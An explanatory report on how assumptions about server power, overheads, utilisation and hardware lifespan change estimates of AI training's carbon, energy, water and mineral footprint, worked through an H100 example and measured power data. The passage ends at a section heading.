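# How assumptions about servers, utilisation, lifespan and data-centre overhead shape estimates of AI's environmental footprint

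## What an AI hardware footprint counts and how it is calculated

Companies and laboratories use servers to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to answer users' requests with them. Each server holds several accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Data centres house these servers and supply them with power and cooling. The environmental footprint of AI hardware is the total emissions and resource use from making, running and scrapping the machines.

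Nobody outside the companies can measure this total directly. For *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) had far better access than most analysts, because the AI laboratory Kyutai gave them logs of the 3,534 training runs behind most of its speech model Moshi. They still had no electricity readings, so they worked from GPU-hours (one GPU assigned to a task for one hour), the manufacturers' power ratings and the Kyutai researchers' estimate of how heavily the chips had been used. For everything else, such as how long the servers will last, they took assumptions from earlier studies. Their inputs describe one server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs in enough detail to follow the whole calculation.

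### Operational and embodied impact

Operational impact comes from the electricity and cooling that hardware needs while it runs, and depends heavily on the local power grid. Embodied impact comes from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Most of it occurs before the server is switched on, so analysts who want to attribute some of it to a particular model have to spread it over the server's hours of use, which is called amortisation.

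Researchers usually add the two together using life cycle assessment (LCA), a framework set out in the standards ISO 14040 and 14044. An LCA follows a product from the extraction of raw materials through manufacturing, transport and use to the end of its life. "Cradle-to-grave" studies cover all these stages, while "cradle-to-gate" studies stop when the product leaves the factory. The main reason to look at several stages is that improvements in one can cause damage in another. A more efficient chip, for example, saves electricity but may take more energy and chemicals to produce.

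The term "life cycle" covers different stages in different AI studies. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works published between 2019 and 2025, found that some authors use it for training and inference (running a finished model) alone, while others include data collection, buildings and hardware manufacturing. Disposal gets especially little coverage. López-Rauhut and colleagues left it out for lack of reliable data, so their embodied figures cover production and part of transport. They also counted only the direct effects of developing their model, Moshi, and excluded any environmental harm or benefit from what people later do with it.

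### What the impact is stated "per"

Every LCA needs a functional unit, which describes the service whose impact is being assessed. López-Rauhut and colleagues used the development and public release of one real-time speech model with a delay of 200 milliseconds. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) used a template: the complete training of one model with a given number of GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, in a given place and year. They applied it to the language model BLOOM (1.08 million GPU-hours in France) and to GPT-4 (57 million in Iowa, a figure based on unofficial estimates). They warned against comparing the two results, since the models do different things.

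Many calculations use the GPU-hour as an intermediate step towards the functional unit. It is a convenient common unit but a poor measure of service, because some chips do more work in an hour than others. Falk and colleagues put the A100's computing power at nearly 2.5 times that of the previous generation, so an hour on the newer chip can have a higher impact even if the chip has a lower impact for a given piece of work.

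A footprint assessment can be attributional, giving each activity a share of existing impacts, or consequential, estimating what would change if the activity did or did not take place. For a job run overnight on servers that would otherwise have stood idle, an attributional estimate includes a full share of the servers' manufacturing, while a consequential estimate includes only the additional electricity, plus some manufacturing if the extra demand eventually leads the operator to buy more machines. López-Rauhut and colleagues and Falk and colleagues both chose the attributional approach, Falk and colleagues partly because readers without LCA training find it easier to interpret. Their totals therefore do not estimate the impacts that would have been avoided without the training.

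### Impact categories

Most AI footprints cover only greenhouse gases. Analysts convert each gas to carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) according to how much it warms the climate. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) give the example of methane, counting one tonne as 25 tonnes of CO2e based on its warming over a century.

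López-Rauhut and colleagues add three more indicators. Primary energy, measured in megajoules, is the energy taken from nature, including what power plants lose in generating electricity. Water consumption is the water that does not return to its source, mostly because it evaporates. Abiotic depletion is the use of scarce minerals, metals or fossil resources. They express it in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each material by its scarcity.

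Whether electricity use or manufacturing has the larger impact can depend on the indicator chosen. Falk and colleagues took an A100 apart, analysed its materials and assessed 16 impact categories. For the training of GPT-4, electricity use accounted for 96% of the climate impact, while manufacturing accounted for 94% of the cancer-related toxicity. Much of that toxicity, which a carbon footprint does not measure, traces back to the copper in the heatsink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip.

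### Whose electricity: location-based and market-based accounting

The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the data centre operates, while the market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company contracts to buy. Under the market-based method, a company with enough wind and solar contracts can report operational emissions near zero on a coal-heavy grid. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, one of the most widely used frameworks for company emissions, requires the location-based figure and, where contract information exists, the market-based one. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), a proposal to make large companies match their contracts to their hourly consumption met low support, and the protocol's board has asked for further work on several market-based approaches.

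### How estimates came to include manufacturing

Early estimates covered only electricity. For *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum sampled the power draw of GPUs, processors and memory while training language models for up to a day. They scaled the result to the published training times, then multiplied it by a data-centre overhead of 1.58 and the average US emission factor. Some later model reports counted less. *LLaMA* (2023) multiplies GPU-hours by GPU power and data-centre overhead, leaving out the rest of the server. *Chasing Carbon* (2020), by Gupta, Kim and colleagues, included manufacturing and found that construction, hardware and the supply chain caused 23 times the emissions of operations at Facebook in 2019. The ratio was that high largely because of renewable energy purchases. At the company's Prineville data centre,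 reported operational emissions fell almost to zero while electricity use kept rising. In *Sustainable AI* (2022), Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues assigned each AI task a share of the server's manufacturing emissions in proportion to the time it used. Manufacturing made up roughly 30% of total emissions under location-based accounting, and more than half once carbon-free energy was counted, although they had to use an Apple computer as a stand-in for an AI server. Luccioni and colleagues then estimated the footprint of a single large model, BLOOM. Its final training caused 24.7 tonnes of CO2e from the electricity used for active computing. Adding 14.6 tonnes for idle machines and infrastructure and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing brings the total to 50.5 tonnes.

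### The general formula

The calculation that emerged from this work has two parts:

Operational impact = H × P × K × PUE × I

Embodied impact = H ÷ (L × A) × M

The table defines each symbol and gives its value for one GPU-hour on the server that López-Rauhut and colleagues describe, an Nvidia DGX H100 in Paris.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | GPU-hours used by the task | 1 |
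| P | Server power per GPU: the draw of the whole server divided by its number of GPUs | 9.25 kW ÷ 8 = 1.16 kW |
| K | Cluster overhead: a multiplier for the storage, management and network equipment that servers share | 1.11 |
| PUE | Power usage effectiveness: the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment | 1.25 |
| I | Carbon intensity: greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity | 41 g CO2e/kWh (France, 2024) |
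| L | Lifespan of the hardware in hours | 4 years = 35,040 hours |
| A | Allocation rate: the share of its life that the hardware spends assigned to work | 60% |
| M | Manufacturing impact per GPU, including the GPU's share of the server around it | 5.43 tonnes ÷ 8 = 679 kg CO2e |

The 9.25 kW is an estimate that adds up the power draw of the server's components, with the GPUs at 95% of their rated power. The 5.43 tonnes is also a sum over parts.

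The operational formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any one of them produces a 10% error in the result. The embodied formula divides by the lifespan and the allocation rate. Halving either one doubles the embodied impact of each GPU-hour, because the same manufacturing impact is spread over half as many useful hours.

The allocation rate also treats manufacturing and electricity inconsistently. At 60%, the hours in use carry the manufacturing impact of the 40% of the time when nobody is using the server, but not the electricity it draws during that time. López-Rauhut and colleagues leave that electricity out because they assume the cloud company gave the spare machines to other customers. This is reasonable for one project but hard to reconcile with a fleet that is unassigned 40% of the time. Falk and colleagues include idle power in their electricity equation, at 85 watts per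 GPU, but it drops out of their main result only because they assume that training clusters are never idle.

Another mismatch is that K and PUE include the electricity used by shared storage and cooling, while M covers only the server itself. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of a French supercomputer, estimates the manufacturing emissions of the machine's H100 section at 2,169 tonnes. The servers account for 748 tonnes of this, cooling for 612, storage for 541 and the power supply chain for 268. Cooling and power equipment last 20 to 25 years, however, compared with the 10 years assumed for the servers. Dividing each item's emissions by its lifetime raises the servers' share from about a third to roughly 42%. An embodied figure that covers only the servers could therefore be less than half of the full one, though this supercomputer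 has an unusually large cooling plant and a single case cannot establish a general rule.

### The running example: one GPU-hour on an H100 server

Each GPU's share of the server's power is 1.16 kW. Cluster overhead raises this to 1.28 kW, and data-centre overhead (PUE) raises it to 1.60 kW, so one GPU-hour uses about 1.6 kWh of electricity. At the average carbon intensity of French electricity, 41 g CO2e/kWh, this results in about 66 g of CO2e.

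For the embodied part, a GPU allocated 60% of the time over four years is assigned work for 21,024 hours. Spreading 679 kg over those hours gives about 32 g per GPU-hour. This brings the total to 98 g per GPU-hour, about a third of which comes from manufacturing.

On the average US grid, at 384 g/kWh, the same 1.6 kWh causes about 616 g of emissions. The embodied part stays at 32 g, because making the server takes the same materials and factory energy wherever it is used, so its share of the total falls to 5%. Over the server's working life, running it causes about 11 tonnes of emissions in France or 104 tonnes in the United States, compared with 5.4 tonnes for making it.

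These figures are calculated from López-Rauhut and colleagues' inputs, not measured. Multiplying 98 g per GPU-hour by the Moshi project's 3.26 million GPU-hours gives 319 tonnes, which matches the paper's total.

The example helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether manufacturing matters. With these inputs, operational and embodied emissions are equal at a carbon intensity of about 20 g/kWh. Average grid electricity in France and the United States is above that level, so operation dominates in both countries. With the same hardware and electricity use, a company that covers its consumption with wind and solar contracts can have a market-based figure well below 20 g/kWh, and then manufacturing dominates, as Gupta and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found.

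The choice of which equipment to count matters about as much. Using the narrow formula in *LLaMA* and the H100's rated power of 700 watts, a GPU-hour at the same PUE would take 0.88 kWh, a little over half of the 1.6 kWh above. The difference is the electricity used by the rest of the server and the cluster.

The same method works for the other indicators. The analyst replaces the carbon intensity with the energy, water or minerals used to produce each kilowatt-hour, and M with the corresponding impact of manufacturing. The water calculation also adds a term for the water the data centre evaporates in its own cooling. The table gives the results for one GPU-hour, again calculated from the inputs of López-Rauhut and colleagues.

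| Indicator, per GPU-hour | Operational | Embodied | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, France | 66 g CO2e | 32 g CO2e | 33% |
| Greenhouse gases, United States | 616 g CO2e | 32 g CO2e | 5% |
| Primary energy, France | 20.5 MJ | 0.4 MJ | 2% |
| Abiotic depletion, France | 0.08 mg antimony eq. | 2.4 mg antimony eq. | 97% |
| Water, France | 5.7 litres | not estimated | unknown |

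Electricity therefore contributes very little to the mineral footprint, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions about lifespan and allocation. The 97% figure is slightly imprecise because the embodied factors for parts other than the GPU include some fossil resources and the operational factor does not, but the gap is far too wide for this to change the conclusion.

Only about 0.3 of the 5.7 litres of water evaporates at the data centre. Power plants consume the rest, because France relies on nuclear and hydroelectric generation, which consume a lot of water. On the US grid, the total drops to about 4 litres. Moving the same work from France to the United States would therefore multiply its operational carbon emissions by nine and cut its operational water consumption by nearly a third. Neither water figure includes the water used to make the chips. López-Rauhut and colleagues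 expect this to be considerable, but judged that assigning it to individual components was beyond their expertise.

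## Server configuration and the power a server draws

Every operational figure in the running example is based on the 9.25 kW that López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed for one DGX H100 server. Measurements of similar servers suggest this is too high, with most of the excess in the power assumed for fans, network cards and other non-GPU parts.

### Three ways to obtain server power

An analyst can take the manufacturer's rated maximum, add up the components, or measure.

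The rated maximum power is the easiest figure to find, but it can refer to the whole server or to the chip alone. Nvidia rates the DGX H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW for each of its eight GPUs, and the H100 chip at 700 W. The narrow formula in *LLaMA* uses the chip's rating. For the H100, using the server's rating instead raises the estimated electricity per GPU-hour by 82%.

To calculate a component sum, analysts multiply each part's power rating by its power fraction, the share of that rating it draws while working, and add the results. Measuring a server's power requires access to a server running a comparable job, which few outside analysts have.

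Server power ratings are high because engineers use them to size cables and circuit breakers, where too little capacity does more harm than too much. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, engineers planned each rack for five 8-GPU H100 servers at 10.2 kW each. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of these servers drew no more than 8.48 kW, even in a stress test. Six servers at that peak would draw about 50.9 kW, slightly less than the 51 kW planned for five.

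### The component sum in the Moshi study

| Component | Calculation | Assumed draw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 × 700 W × 0.95 | 5,320 W | 58% |
| Processors | 2 × 350 W × 0.05 | 35 W | under 1% |
| Memory | 32 modules × 3.94 W | 126 W | 1% |
| Everything else | 10,200 − 5,600 − 700 − 126 W | about 3,770 W | 41% |
| Total | | about 9,250 W | |

The power fractions of 95% for GPUs and 5% for processors come from the Kyutai researchers' observations of their own runs. "Everything else" covers the fans, drives, network cards and motherboard. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the full ratings of the GPUs and processors, along with the memory's power, from the server's 10,200 W maximum. This remainder includes any safety margin that Nvidia built into the 10,200 W, so that margin is counted as electricity the server uses.

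Following earlier work on similar servers, they also held the remainder constant during training. Their estimate of server power then reduces to a simple formula, where *f* is the GPUs' power fraction:

Server power = 5,600 W × *f* + 3,931 W

The constant is the remainder plus the processors and memory. If it is 500 W too high, so is the server's estimated draw at every level of load. The constant also makes the estimate fairly insensitive to how hard the GPUs work. Cutting *f* from 95% to 50% lowers the GPUs' power by 47% but the server's by only 27%.

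With enough sensors, researchers can measure such a remainder directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) metered the total power of a small server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, then subtracted the metered power of the GPUs, processors and memory. The remainder included the power used by fans, drives and the baseboard, as well as losses in the power supply and voltage regulators, which a list of components can easily miss.

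Parts other than GPUs and processors tend to take a smaller share of server power in measurements than in the Moshi study. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) reports that these parts took about 27% of server power on a cluster called Alex under mixed workloads, with fans accounting for 6%. The comparable share in the Moshi calculation, including memory, is 42%. Alex is a different machine, so this is only weak evidence that the Moshi study assigns too much power to these parts. Measurements of H100 servers provide a better test.

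### What H100 servers draw in practice

Latif and colleagues measured the power drawn by one 8-GPU server at the distribution units in its rack while training an image classifier (ResNet) and a language model (Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), by Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, combines data from these runs with results that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Every server in the table has eight H100 GPUs and is rated at 10.2 kW.

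| Workload | Servers | Average power | Peak power | Average as share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 7.79 kW | 8.42 kW | 76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 | 7.73 kW | 8.73 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3 175B | 64 | 7.67 kW | 8.45 kW | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 6.78 kW | 7.32 kW | 66% |
| ResNet, benchmark run | 1 | 6.76 kW | 6.88 kW | 66% |
| ResNet, benchmark run | 8 | 6.36 kW | 7.89 kW | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64 | 5.91 kW | 8.76 kW | 58% |
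| ResNet, large batches | 1 | 5.76 kW | 6.48 kW | 56% |
| ResNet, small batches | 1 | 4.60 kW | 5.02 kW | 45% |

Heavy language-model training settles at around 7.7 to 7.8 kW per server, whether it runs on one server or 64. The average for Llama 2 70B on 64 servers is lower, but that run lasted only about two minutes, so start-up probably explains much of the difference. Even the highest momentary draw, 8.76 kW, is 14% below the server's rating and about 5% below the average draw that López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed.

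A lower power draw does not necessarily mean a smaller footprint. The two Brookhaven ResNet runs did the same training with batches of 512 and 4,096 images. The small-batch run drew over 1 kW less on average, but it took 27 hours and used 123 kWh, compared with five hours and 30 kWh for the large-batch run.

Newkirk and colleagues also compared ways of estimating energy use when only the type of job and its duration are available. Multiplying by the server's rating gave an average error of 37%, and using only the GPUs' ratings gave 27%. They then fitted a curve to the measurements:

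Server power = 1.86 kW + β × log(*x*) ÷ (5.11 + log(*x*))

Here 1.86 kW is the draw of an idle server, and *x* is the number of arithmetic operations each server performs in one training step. β is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image classifiers. The average error fell to 11%, and to 5% on four runs not used for fitting. As *x* grows, the curve for language models approaches 8.75 kW, so the predicted draw never reaches 9.25 kW.

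Newkirk and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s in Iowa would use 49 GWh over 90 days of training, based on the fitted curve's 7.3 kW per server. Using the rated 10.2 kW instead raised the estimate to 68 GWh and added about 8,100 tonnes of CO2e. Their benchmarks are small next to commercial training runs, and they note that larger clusters may behave differently.

### Where the component sum goes wrong

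One of the Brookhaven stress tests can be used to check the Moshi study's figure for the power drawn by everything except the GPUs. With all eight GPUs at full load and no extra work for the processors, the server drew 7.97 kW. If each GPU drew its full 700 W, everything else drew about 2.4 kW, compared with 3.9 kW in the component sum. The 700 W assumption is reasonable, since *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean peak of 696 W per H100 in a stress test on other servers.

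Reducing the figure for the rest of the server from 3.9 kW to 2.4 kW, while leaving the GPUs at 95%, lowers the total to 7.7 kW, almost exactly what the heavy language-model runs drew. The assumed GPU power therefore looks sound, and the overestimate of about 1.5 kW comes from the rest of the server.

Holding the remainder constant also causes an error at low loads. The formula reproduces the 4.60 kW of the small-batch ResNet run only if each GPU draws 84 W. An H100 draws about 73 W when idle, so 84 W is too low for these GPUs, which monitoring software recorded at an average utilisation of 36%. Part of the remainder must therefore fall when the GPUs have less to do, as one would expect of fan power.

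The Brookhaven server has AMD processors, while the servers Kyutai rented have Intel ones. It also has less memory, and its network cards and fans may differ. But the Sustainable Metal Cloud servers, which have Intel processors and 2,000 GB of memory, drew about as much power as the Brookhaven server for similar work.

### Limits of the measurements

A reported "server power" may cover only part of the server. Vercellino and colleagues measured servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies that each had four H100 GPUs and two processors, but counted only the power drawn by those six chips. The 3,520 W rating they give for a server is the sum of the six chips' ratings. While answering requests with the language model Llama 3 70B, a server levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kW, or about 0.7 kW per GPU. The Brookhaven server drew 0.97 kW per GPU when training Llama 2, partly because its figure includes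 the fans, memory and power-supply losses that Vercellino and colleagues left out.

Power sensors also have errors. Nvidia states an error of plus or minus 5% for the sensors on its GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that readings from rack power supplies at Meta were consistently too high when checked against an oscilloscope. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings because it agrees best with more accurate sensors upstream. Neither error is large enough to explain a 24% gap between the heaviest training runs and the rating.

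### The running example with measured power

The table shows estimates for one GPU-hour, recalculated with different values for server power. Cluster overhead stays at 1.11 and data-centre overhead (PUE) at 1.25. The emissions figures cover operation only.

| Source of the power figure | Server power per GPU | Electricity per GPU-hour | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rating | 1.28 kW | 1.77 kWh | 73 g | 679 g |
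| Component sum | 1.16 kW | 1.60 kWh | 66 g | 616 g |
| Measured, Llama 2 13B | 0.97 kW | 1.35 kWh | 55 g | 519 g |
| GPU rating only | 0.70 kW | 0.97 kWh | 40 g | 373 g |
| Measured, ResNet with small batches | 0.58 kW | 0.80 kWh | 33 g | 306 g |

The Llama 2 run is the best match for a project like Moshi, which consisted largely of heavy training. Using that run's figures lowers the estimated electricity per GPU-hour by 16%. Including the 32 g for manufacturing, the total in France falls from 98 g to 88 g, and manufacturing's share rises from 33% to 37%. The estimate for the whole Moshi project would fall from 319 tonnes to about 286.

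Estimates based on rated power can be too high or too low. Using the server's rating overstates the electricity for the Llama 2 run by 31%, while using only the GPUs' ratings understates it by 28%. For the small-batch ResNet run, even the estimate from the GPUs' ratings alone is too high.

### Google's measurements of five TPU generations

Google owns its machines, so it can measure their power instead of relying on ratings. For *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), Schneider, Xu and colleagues did this for Google's modern TPUs across its data centres. They preferred measurement because energy use depends heavily on software and workload, and can vary by 60% among deployed TPU v4 machines alone.

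They published the mean power of each type of machine and the mean power per TPU without the host, the conventional computer that feeds data to the TPUs. The difference is the host's share.

| TPU | TPUs per machine | Whole machine | TPUs alone | Host | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 8 | 1,184 W | 600 W | 584 W | 49% |
| v4 (2020) | 4 | 1,167 W | 656 W | 511 W | 44% |
| v5e (2023) | 8 | 1,171 W | 528 W | 643 W | 55% |
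| v5p (2023) | 4 | 2,176 W | 1,324 W | 852 W | 39% |
| v6e (2024) | 8 | 2,173 W | 1,224 W | 949 W | 44% |

A v5e machine draws 2.2 times as much power as its TPUs alone, and a v5p machine draws 1.6 times as much. An estimate that counted only the accelerators would therefore miss more than half of the v5e machine's electricity.

These shares are only weak evidence for the 42% that López-Rauhut and colleagues assigned to the parts other than GPUs, as against the roughly 30% those parts took in the Brookhaven stress test. Google's figures are averages over machines in ordinary service, including slack periods, when a host still needs power even though its accelerators have little to do. TPUs also draw far less than H100s (66 W each in a v5e machine and 331 W in a v5p), so a host of the same size makes up a larger share of the total. Google's results show that leaving out the host is a serious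 error, but its percentages cannot be applied to other companies' servers.

### How many accelerators share a host

Each GPU's share of the host varies widely because servers with very different numbers of GPUs commonly have two processors. The small Blackwell server described above has two 330 W processors for two GPUs, or 330 W of rated processor power per GPU. The figure is 180 W in the four-GPU servers that Vercellino and colleagues used, and 88 W in a DGX H100.

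*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) assumes that GPT-4's servers each had four GPUs, two processors and 512 GB of memory, because the model's developer has not published the configuration. It bases the GPUs' electricity use on their rated power. The resulting estimate is 27.4 GWh before data-centre overhead, or 0.48 kWh per GPU-hour. If the real servers had eight GPUs with the same processors and memory, each GPU's share of the electricity used by those components would be half as large, as would its share of the impact of manufacturing them.

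The host does draw more power, though, when the number of accelerators doubles, because more accelerators need more cooling and more network connections. In Google's data, for example, the host in an eight-TPU v5e machine draws 26% more than the host in a four-TPU v4 machine. Host power per TPU therefore falls from 128 W to 80 W, a drop of about 38%, compared with 50% if the host's power had stayed the same.

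Energy use is harder to estimate for jobs that use only part of a server. The experiments for *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) included a job that ran on one GPU of an eight-GPU server while the other seven were idle. The server consumed 210.9 kJ during the run, 3.9 times the 54.5 kJ consumed by the GPU in use. Starting the job raised the server's power draw by 349 W, of which the GPU accounted for 270 W and the host for about 80 W.

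All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The whole-server reading is appropriate if the job prevents anyone else from using the other GPUs. The increase of 349 W is closer to the consequential approach, because it measures the power the job added. On a server shared with other users, the whole-server reading overstated a job's energy about elevenfold, because it included the energy used by everyone else's work.

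### Blackwell GPUs and rack-scale systems

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have higher power ratings than the H100, at 1,000 W for the B200 and 1,100 W for the B300. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured both running several image models at full speed in eight-GPU servers. On a large vision transformer, the GPUs drew 95% to 97% of their rating. On a convolutional network, an older type of image model, the B300 drew 36%, or about 400 W, apparently because it spent much of the time waiting between small operations. They sampled one GPU in each server and did not report the whole server's power.

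Many Blackwell GPUs are in Nvidia's NVL72 racks rather than in separate eight-GPU servers. Each rack connects 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat it as one machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 version as 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two processors, plus nine trays of switches that link the GPUs. An analyst who counts each compute tray as a server will leave out these switches.

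*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) gives the design power for three generations of the rack. The per-GPU figures that exclude switches come from that paper, and the others are the whole rack's power divided by 72.

| Rack | Design power | Per GPU, without switch trays | Per GPU, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 1.45 kW | 1.67 kW |
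| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 1.66 kW | 1.88 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 220 kW | 2.63 kW | 3.06 kW |

The split is uncertain because there is no public power figure for the GB200 and GB300 switch trays, so the paper assumes 1.7 kW for each. The Vera Rubin total comes from industry analysts and a server maker. All of these figures are design values, comparable to the H100 server's design value of 10.2 kW rather than its measured 7.79 kW.

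Meta's experience suggests that racks, too, draw less power than their ratings imply. Its version of the GB200 system holds 36 GPUs per rack, with one processor for each GPU. Adding up the components at full power gave 72.1 kW. Ardestani and colleagues reduced this to 49.2 kW, or 1.37 kW per GPU, by limiting each GPU to 960 W instead of 1,200 W, lowering the allowances for parts that seldom run at full power, and subtracting roughly another tenth because the components rarely peak together. When they later tested the running racks with a language model, a limit of 1,020 W per GPU kept the corrected readings close to the 49.2 kW budget. An estimate based on the full-power sum would have been nearly 50% too high.

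Meta chose to make part of this reduction. Simulations had indicated that lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would reduce each GPU's performance by only 5%, and the power saved let Meta install more GPUs. An operator with electricity to spare might leave the limit at 1,200 W, so the same hardware can draw different amounts of power in different data centres.

### Networking, storage and management

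Servers also depend on equipment outside the rack or chassis, and the cluster overhead factor covers that equipment. López-Rauhut and colleagues derived their value of 1.11 from Nvidia's documentation for the SuperPOD, the cluster design that Kyutai used.

Meta allowed more power for equipment outside the GPU racks. In its GB200 cluster, the network that connects GPUs in different racks needs 11.1 kW for every pair of racks, about 11% of the racks' own power. Storage and the ordinary servers that prepare data add roughly another 10%, bringing the total to about 1.2 times the racks' own power. For H100s, Meta's figures are 6% for the network and 10% for supporting services, which gives a multiple of about 1.16. The newer cluster needs a larger network partly because Meta chose to give each GPU twice the external bandwidth of Nvidia's reference design. These are planning budgets, and the actual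 draw could be lower.

Whether to apply the 1.11 factor depends on what the server figure already includes. Schneider and colleagues excluded network equipment and separate storage from their TPU measurements, so an estimate for a whole cluster has to add them. Newkirk and colleagues divided the reported network power among the servers in their multi-server runs, so multiplying those averages by 1.11 would count the network twice. The Llama 2 13B run is a safer basis for the running example because it used a single server.

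Using Meta's 1.16 instead of 1.11 raises the measured version of the running example from 1.35 to 1.41 kWh per GPU-hour, which is still 12% below the original 1.60 kWh.

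## Utilisation: how hard and how often the hardware works

The Brookhaven server drew 0.97 kW per GPU during a heavy training run. Servers also spend time waiting for a customer, data or the next request, which raises the footprint of every useful hour. Most papers describe this waiting with the word "utilisation", which has at least four meanings.

### Four quantities with one name

| Quantity | Definition | Where it enters the calculation |
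|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | Share of its life that hardware spends assigned to work | Spreads the manufacturing impact, and sets how many idle hours stand behind each useful one |
| Duty cycle | Share of the time that a chip is busy | Average power over longer periods |
| Power fraction | A working chip's actual power draw divided by its rated power | Server power |
| Share of peak arithmetic | Operations per second divided by the chip's theoretical maximum | GPU-hours, if the analyst works them out from a count of operations |

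A training job at Google shows how much these measures can differ. Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 32 machines, each with eight TPU v6e chips. The machines were assigned to the job throughout, so their allocation rate was 100%. Counting only the moments when every machine had a duty cycle of at least 80%, each machine drew an average of 3,156 W, 45% more than the average v6e machine in Google's fleet. But dividing the job's emissions per training step by its emissions per operation gives only about 120 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly 13% of its theoretical peak of 918 trillion. A chip can count as busy while much of its circuitry waits for data from memory or other chips.

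The same kind of calculation gives a fleet average of roughly 10% of peak for the v6e and 20% for the v5p. Running at a lower share of peak increases the number of chip-hours a model needs, though it does not change the footprint of each chip-hour. Training GPT-3 required about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would take 190,000 chip-hours at the v5p's peak speed and 950,000 at 20% of peak. An analyst who mistook an 80% duty cycle for the share of peak would underestimate the hours by a factor of four.

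None of the four quantities measures whether the work was worth doing. In the Moshi logs, 1,472 of the 3,534 training runs failed. Debugging and failed runs together took almost 14% of the computing time, and those hours all count as allocated.

### Idle time and energy per useful hour

Hardware draws power while it waits, so each useful hour costs more energy when there are more idle hours behind it. Falk and colleagues assume that an A100 draws 400 W when working and 85 W when nobody has assigned it a task. With an allocation rate of *A*, their model gives:

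Energy per useful hour = 400 Wh + 85 Wh × (1 − *A*) ÷ *A*

The term (1 − *A*) ÷ *A* is the number of idle hours per useful hour.

| Allocation rate | Idle hours per useful hour | Energy per useful hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 400 Wh | none |
| 85% | 0.18 | 415 Wh | 4% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 457 Wh | 14% |
| 50% | 1 | 485 Wh | 21% |
| 30% | 2.33 | 598 Wh | 50% |

The penalty is small at high allocation rates and grows quickly below about 50%.

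The H100 server in the running example behaves similarly, drawing 1.86 kW when idle and 7.79 kW when training Llama 2. At the Moshi study's allocation rate of 60%, attributing idle electricity to the useful hours raises consumption by 16%, from 1.35 to 1.57 kWh per GPU-hour, including cluster and data-centre overheads. In France, the total footprint of a GPU-hour rises from 88 g to 96 g of CO2e. This is close to the original estimate of 98 g, which left out idle power but overestimated the power a working server draws.

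These results depend on how much power idle hardware draws. In Falk and colleagues' A100 model, it is 21% of working power. Schneider and colleagues use a much higher figure for underutilised machines, about 60% of average power. They take this from a 2007 paper on power in large data centres, so it is not a measurement of AI chips. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because average power includes the idle periods. For a machine that is busy half the time, 60% of average power equals 43% of working power. Idle time would then add 43% to the energy of each useful hour, about twice the 21% in the A100 model.

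A GPU can also be idle with or without a program loaded, and the two states draw very different amounts of power. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 Nvidia GPUs in an academic cluster every second for a month. One of them, an L40S, drew about 35 W with no program loaded. With a program loaded but doing nothing, it drew about 110 W, because the chip kept its clock speed high. This probably lets work resume quickly, but in a controlled test the power was still high after 2,048 seconds of idling. An analyst who used the 35 W figure for a GPU with a model loaded would miss about two-thirds of its idle energy.

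Owners of small servers can avoid most idle electricity use by switching them off between jobs. In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) measured a one-GPU server that drew 80 W when idle and 0.2 W when off. They then modelled six years of a fixed daily workload in Germany. Leaving the server on between jobs raised total emissions, including those from manufacturing, by 64% if the workload initially kept it busy 30% of the time, and by 16% if the workload initially kept it busy 90% of the time. Emissions from electricity alone more than doubled in the 30% case.

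### Who is charged for idle energy

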